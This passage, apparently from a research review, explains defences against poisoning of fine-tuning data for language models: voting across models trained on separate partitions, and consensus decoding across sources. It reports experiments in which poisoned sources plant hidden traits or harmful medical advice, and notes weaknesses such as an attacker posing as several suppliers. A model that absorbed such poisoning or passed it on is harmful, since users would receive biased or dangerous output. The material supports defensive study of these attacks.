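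Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a model that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 training samples into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part, and had the copies vote on the tool. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 samples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool won. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. The guarantee doesn't mean the choice is correct, because a unanimous vote for the wrong tool is as hard to change as one for the right tool.

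Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 samples.

Longer text was harder to guarantee. With the preference data split into 20 parts, the basic method guaranteed on average only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned sample. But when an actual attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, it succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and at most 5.7% of the time on the 20 voting models. The guarantee does not explain this result, because almost every part must have contained poison.

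### One teacher in every part

After regeneration, the number of original poisoned samples no longer limits the number of corrupted parts. If one teacher writes all 50,000 answers in a dataset, its answers go into all 50 parts. At an infection rate of 0.2%, about 100 answers contain the payload, and hashing spreads them across about 43 parts. A vote of 35 to 15 can withstand only nine corrupted parts.

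A hidden trait is worse, because every part contains it in the same proportion. All 50 models may learn to prefer Catholicism and vote for it unanimously. The formula would then give its highest possible guarantee to an output the attacker wanted. The guarantee is still mathematically correct, but it covers only changes to the dataset the developer received, which already contained the trait from the teacher. A single biased rewriter or a poisoned base model causes the same problem.

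Records of origin partly solve this problem by letting the developer assign samples to parts by teacher instead of by hash. With ten teachers and five parts for each, one poisoned teacher corrupts five of the 50 parts. A vote of 35 to 15 can withstand one poisoned teacher but not two. Assigning samples this way requires accurate records and teachers that did not learn from the same poisoned source.

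### Keeping only what the sources agree on

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, also separate the data by source, because a bad source may corrupt every sample it supplies. They fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each source's dataset. These copies then jointly write new answers to the original questions. A fresh copy of the base model, the student, trains only on the new answers.

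The copies combine their probabilities for each token, a process called consensus decoding. Suppose the base model would name pandas as its favourite animal 5% of the time, one copy 40% and another copy 5%. Averaging the two copies gives 22.5%, which keeps half of the increase. The team tried two stricter rules:

- The minimum rule uses the lowest probability that any copy gives the token.
- The base-relative rule keeps a change from the base model only if all the copies changed in the same direction, and then uses the smallest change. Otherwise, it restores the base model's probability.

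In the example, both rules give 5%, before the decoder rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The method assumes that more sources teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. In one test, two sources each taught the model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number lists from a teacher model that favoured pandas, and the other contained lists from a teacher model that favoured eagles. The student trained on base-relative answers added the joke 86.2% of the time, but named pandas or eagles only 0.55 percentage points more often than the base model did.

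A second test used four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four learned to classify short requests, and between one and three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 80. The base model gave one harmful answer.

| Method | One harmful source | Two harmful sources | Three harmful sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all the data together | 17 | 19 | 34 |
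| Averaging the copies' weight changes | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Agreement of any three copies | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student trained on base-relative answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students also classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model. The base-relative rule worked even when three of the four sources were harmful, because one clean copy was enough to block a change and the rule could fall back on a safe base model.

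Requiring every copy to agree can also block useful behaviour. When the team removed the jokes from one of four sources, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Requiring only three copies to agree restored jokes in 104. But that looser rule gave 36 harmful answers when three sources contained bad medical advice, so a developer has to guess how many sources might share a fault.

These tests made agreement easier than it would be in practice. In the medical test, the harmful sources all used one dataset with different random seeds, and the clean sources likewise shared a clean dataset. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether independently collected datasets differ enough for the method to work. They also did not test attackers who know the rule, and they warn that one attacker posing as several suppliers could create false agreement.

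Egan and colleagues, whose own method needs several datasets from one teacher, object that consensus decoding keeps a trait out of the output but doesn't stop any of the copies from learning it. Training a fresh student largely resolves this problem, because the developer can discard the copies. But in another experiment, where five of six sources gave harmful medical advice, the student gave such advice in 12 of 320 answers. The copies deciding together gave it in 5, and a model trained on all the data gave it in 28.

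### Costs and trust

| Defence | Main cost | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Keeping the records, and losing the data it excludes | The suppliers' statements and the teachers they name |
| Detecting model-written text | Running several models over the data | A reference collection of human text |
| Voting over parts | Running every model for each answer | The base model and most of the parts |
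| Consensus decoding with a new student | Writing and training on a second dataset | The base model and the independence of the sources |

Splitting a dataset adds little computation to training, because each sample still goes to only one model. Voting adds most of its computation later, when all 50 models have to run for every answer. Consensus decoding instead requires a large amount of computation once. With four sources, the developer trains four copies, runs all of them and the base model to generate each new token, and then trains the student. After that, only the student has to run.

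Neither method suits pretraining well. Fifty models that each learned from one fiftieth of the web would be much weaker than one model trained on all of it, and most web pages do not come from a small number of identifiable suppliers. Fine-tuning is more promising because the developer can choose the teacher models. Two teachers are enough for the base-relative rule, as the test with pandas and eagles showed. But to judge whether the two are independent, the developer needs records of how both were trained.
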